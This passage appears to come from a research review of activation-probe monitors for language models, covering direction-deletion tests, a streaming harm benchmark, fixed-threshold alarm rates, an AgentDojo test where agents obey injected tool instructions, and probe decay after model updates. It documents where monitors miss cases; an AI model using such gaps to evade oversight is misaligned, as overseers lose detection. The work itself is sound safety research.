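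Close agreement between p(t) and r(t) would not show that the activations contain more information than the text. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a fixed model's input determines its activations. An ideal classifier with the full input could therefore do at least as well as any probe. A probe can still be better in practice, because the model has already done most of the computation that a text classifier would have to learn.

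### Changing the information

Researchers often test whether a model uses the information a probe reads by deleting the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether behaviour changes. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that this deletion leaves the information in place. Jiang trained small transformers and recurrent models on tasks with a known internal state, such as whether the bits so far contain an odd number of ones. After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the edited activations. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

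Suppose, for example, that a reading stores the same value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first number. Deleting that direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y perfectly from the second number. If the later layers use the first number, behaviour collapses although the information is still there. If they use the second, behaviour does not change although the model depends on the information. The researcher therefore cannot tell from either result whether the model needs the information.

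Jiang's alternative is to fit a probe, delete its direction, fit another, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance or the number of directions reaches a limit. The researcher then deletes all these directions while the model runs and compares the damage with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions.

This reversed the conclusion on two of the tasks. Deleting one direction had lowered accuracy by at most 4.9 per cent, but deleting the full set removed 78 to 98 per cent of the models' above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and model. Random deletions removed at most 3.9 per cent. One training run provides an example of good evidence that information is unused. After Jiang deleted 23 directions, a new probe was 51.4 per cent accurate, where chance was 50, and the model still solved the task.

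Jiang also compared layers in three pretrained models fine-tuned to track how deeply brackets are nested. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Model | Layer with the most accurate probe | Layer where deletion does most damage |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (12 layers) | 11 | 7 |
| Mamba-130M (24 layers) | 23 | 19 |
| Pythia-410M (24 layers) | 22 | 9 |

In Mamba, deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points at layer 19 but by less than one point at layer 23. These tests deleted only one direction at a time, so they measure how sensitive each layer is to a disturbance, not where the model depends on the information. They are still a good reason not to choose a monitor's layer by where edits have the largest effect.

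Deleting many directions also has problems. On the bracket task, the procedure reached its limit of 100 directions in models whose vectors have only 128 numbers. Deleting 100 random directions removed 31 to 64 per cent of above-chance accuracy. In the pretrained models, only four of 16 runs reached chance before the limit. A nonlinear probe might also recover information that no linear probe can. Jiang's models are all small, and their tasks are much simpler than recognising deception or harm.

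Any large edit can push activations outside their normal range, and behaviour may then change because the edit has broken something unrelated. Random edits of the same size help to detect this. Copying activations from a real run on a matched prompt keeps the values more realistic, but can also bring in other differences between the two prompts.

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* that editing a model's activations steered it more easily at tokens where it was more uncertain. An edit may therefore fail after the commitment point even if the same information mattered earlier. A tester should edit the activations both before and after that point, and resample each time.

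### Silence before harm and speed after it

Most harmful replies in standard datasets are harmful almost from the first sentence, so a monitor can do well just by reacting to the request. Ant Group built SingStreamBench to test whether a monitor stays silent until harmful text appears. Besides ordinary examples, it contains:

- harmful requests that the model safely refuses;
- harmless openings with harmless continuations;
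- harmful answers that follow background information or a disclaimer;
- requests preceded by related background text;
- lists of questions in which only one is harmful.

To find where harm begins, a language model reads each reply one sentence at a time and marks the sentence where the text first becomes unsafe. The core set has 210 examples, which people checked, and a larger set has 2,428. The table gives AUROCs on the core set. The first four monitors are probes on the same model, trained on the same data, and the last is a separate text classifier.

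| Monitor | Whole replies | Single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SingProbe | 0.992 | 0.960 |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* method | 0.988 | 0.953 |
| Kelp, a method from Alibaba | 0.994 | 0.909 |
| Equal weight on every token | 0.968 | 0.918 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B, strict setting | 0.967 | 0.890 |

Kelp was the best at recognising harmful replies but the worst of the four probes at locating the harm. Alfano and colleagues found a similar split between conversation labels and chunk labels. The comparison with Qwen3Guard may somewhat favour the probes, because Kimi-K2.6, which marked where the harm started, also helped to label their training data.

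These AUROCs involve no threshold, so they don't give the number of false alarms per harmless reply or the delay in tokens. To measure delay, a tester would use harmless replies to set a threshold, then count the tokens between the start of harm and the first alert. The count could be off by up to a sentence because the labels mark whole sentences.

The benchmark also labels every token before the harm as negative. In the worked example, an alert at token 45 would therefore count as an error, although 90 per cent of continuations from token 40 were harmful. This labelling is right for a monitor that judges the reply so far, but not for one that forecasts. Ant Group's own forecasting experiment rewards high scores on harmless openings that often lead to harm, while SingStreamBench penalises them, so no monitor can score perfectly on both.

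Prepared replies may be easier to classify than replies the model writes itself. On replies to HarmBench requests, SingProbe's F1 was 0.90 for prepared text and 0.76 when the model wrote freely. The test on freely written replies had fewer harmful examples, and its labels came from a vote among other detectors, so the change in text may explain only part of the gap.

### Alarms at a fixed threshold

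Gao requires anyone who claims that a monitor works to specify eight things: what it predicts, what information was available at the time, which cases must not appear in both training and test data, when it takes its reading, what counts as one case, which other monitor it must outperform, how its threshold was set, and what resources it uses. Gao applied these requirements to four tasks. The table gives results for monitors that combine activations with features of the text, with thresholds designed to flag at most 5 or 10 per cent of harmless cases.

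| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught at 5% | Caught at 10% | Actual false alarms at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 2% |
| The model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 9% |
| An agent will obey an injected instruction | 0.799 | 3% | 58% | 20% |
| A web agent will fail its task | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold | – |

Activations clearly helped on the first two tasks. At the 5 per cent setting, text features alone caught 38 per cent of high-stakes requests and 61 per cent of refusals.

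The third task used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which a tool's output contains an attacker's instruction. The monitor read the model's activations just after the agent received that output and before its next action. A version that averaged the activations over the whole input had an AUROC of 0.922 for individual attempts, but at the threshold set for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker in at least one attempt. The threshold set for a 10 per cent rate produced about twice as many false alarms as intended, probably because the test tasks differed from those used to set it.

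On the fourth task, Gao had too few harmless cases to set a threshold. The safest available threshold is the highest score among the m harmless cases in the calibration data. If the true false-alarm rate at that threshold were 5 per cent, the chance of seeing no higher score among m cases would be 0.95^m. This chance falls below 5 per cent only when m is at least 59, and Gao had 23. The cases must be independent, so a thousand tokens from one conversation do not count as a thousand cases.

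Choosing a layer or training method by AUROC can also produce a monitor that catches fewer cases at a given false-alarm rate. In an exploratory test on refusals, training for low false-alarm rates lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised the share of cases caught at a 10 per cent false-alarm rate from 78 to 81 per cent. A similar attempt at a 5 per cent rate lowered the share caught from 72 to 57 per cent.

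None of the four monitors met all of Gao's conditions for a valid alarm. The agent result depends on an unusual scoring method, in which each case pools ten attempts at the same task and a false alarm on any harmless attempt counts against the monitor. Results for single attempts varied widely. Both agent tests used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, so they are weak evidence about activation monitors for agents in general.

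### Who has carried out which steps

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Choose the place on separate data | *LLMs Encode Their Failures*; Gao |
| Rule out surface cues | Revankar and colleagues; Sion |
| Resample from successive points | Bigelow and colleagues; Yamaguchi and colleagues; Kortukov and colleagues |
| Compare the score with r(t) | Ant Group; Kortukov and colleagues |
| Alter the information | Jiang; Tiwari and colleagues |
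| Measure alerts at a fixed threshold | Gao; Alfano and colleagues; Revankar and colleagues |

None of these studies carried out all seven steps. Ant Group carried out the most steps for a safety monitor. It compared scores with resampled outcomes and measured false alarms, but it did not follow r(t) through a reply or alter the information the probe reads. Zur and colleagues combined resampling, linear probes and steering, but to study uncertainty about answers to reasoning questions, not a monitor's alarms.

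A small combined test would take little compute. Suppose a tester takes 50 replies, stops each at ten points, and samples 100 continuations of 300 tokens from each point under each of three conditions: no edit, the real edit and a random edit. That comes to 45 million tokens, about 2.5 per cent of what Bigelow and colleagues generated. The alarm test in step 7 needs many more conversations, but no resampling.

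### After the model is updated

Developers often change a model after they have trained its monitor. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on the last prompt token of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and then tested the same probes on updated versions of the models. The 2,520 comparisons covered four monitoring tasks, six layers and 12 kinds of update.

Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, was nearly harmless, lowering AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1 to 3 per cent of comparisons. Fine-tuning with small sets of added weights lowered it that much in 43 to 54 per cent and left about one probe in seven below 0.70. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57 per cent of comparisons across all updates, against 8 per cent for the probes that Duan calls refusal monitors. Their labels, though, record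 whether a prompt is unsafe, not whether the model refuses it, so the probes' stability doesn't show that a forecast of refusal would survive an update.

AUROC understates how much detection worsens at strict thresholds. For harmfulness, the median AUROC fell by 0.024, while the median share caught at a 1 per cent false-positive rate fell by ten percentage points. The loss may also depend on token position. In a small check of 12 comparisons, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes on the reply and by 0.030 for probes on the prompt.

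The information usually survived the update. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUROC. Duan also ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but the standard was lenient, since a repair only had to recover half the lost AUROC or bring it back above 0.70.

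Duan measured only whether the probes could still classify prompts. Fine-tuning can also change how often the model misbehaves and how early in a reply its behaviour becomes fixed. A realigned probe may therefore classify harmful prompts as well as before and still alert too late. A monitor that forecasts behaviour needs new estimates of r(t) as well as a repaired p(t).
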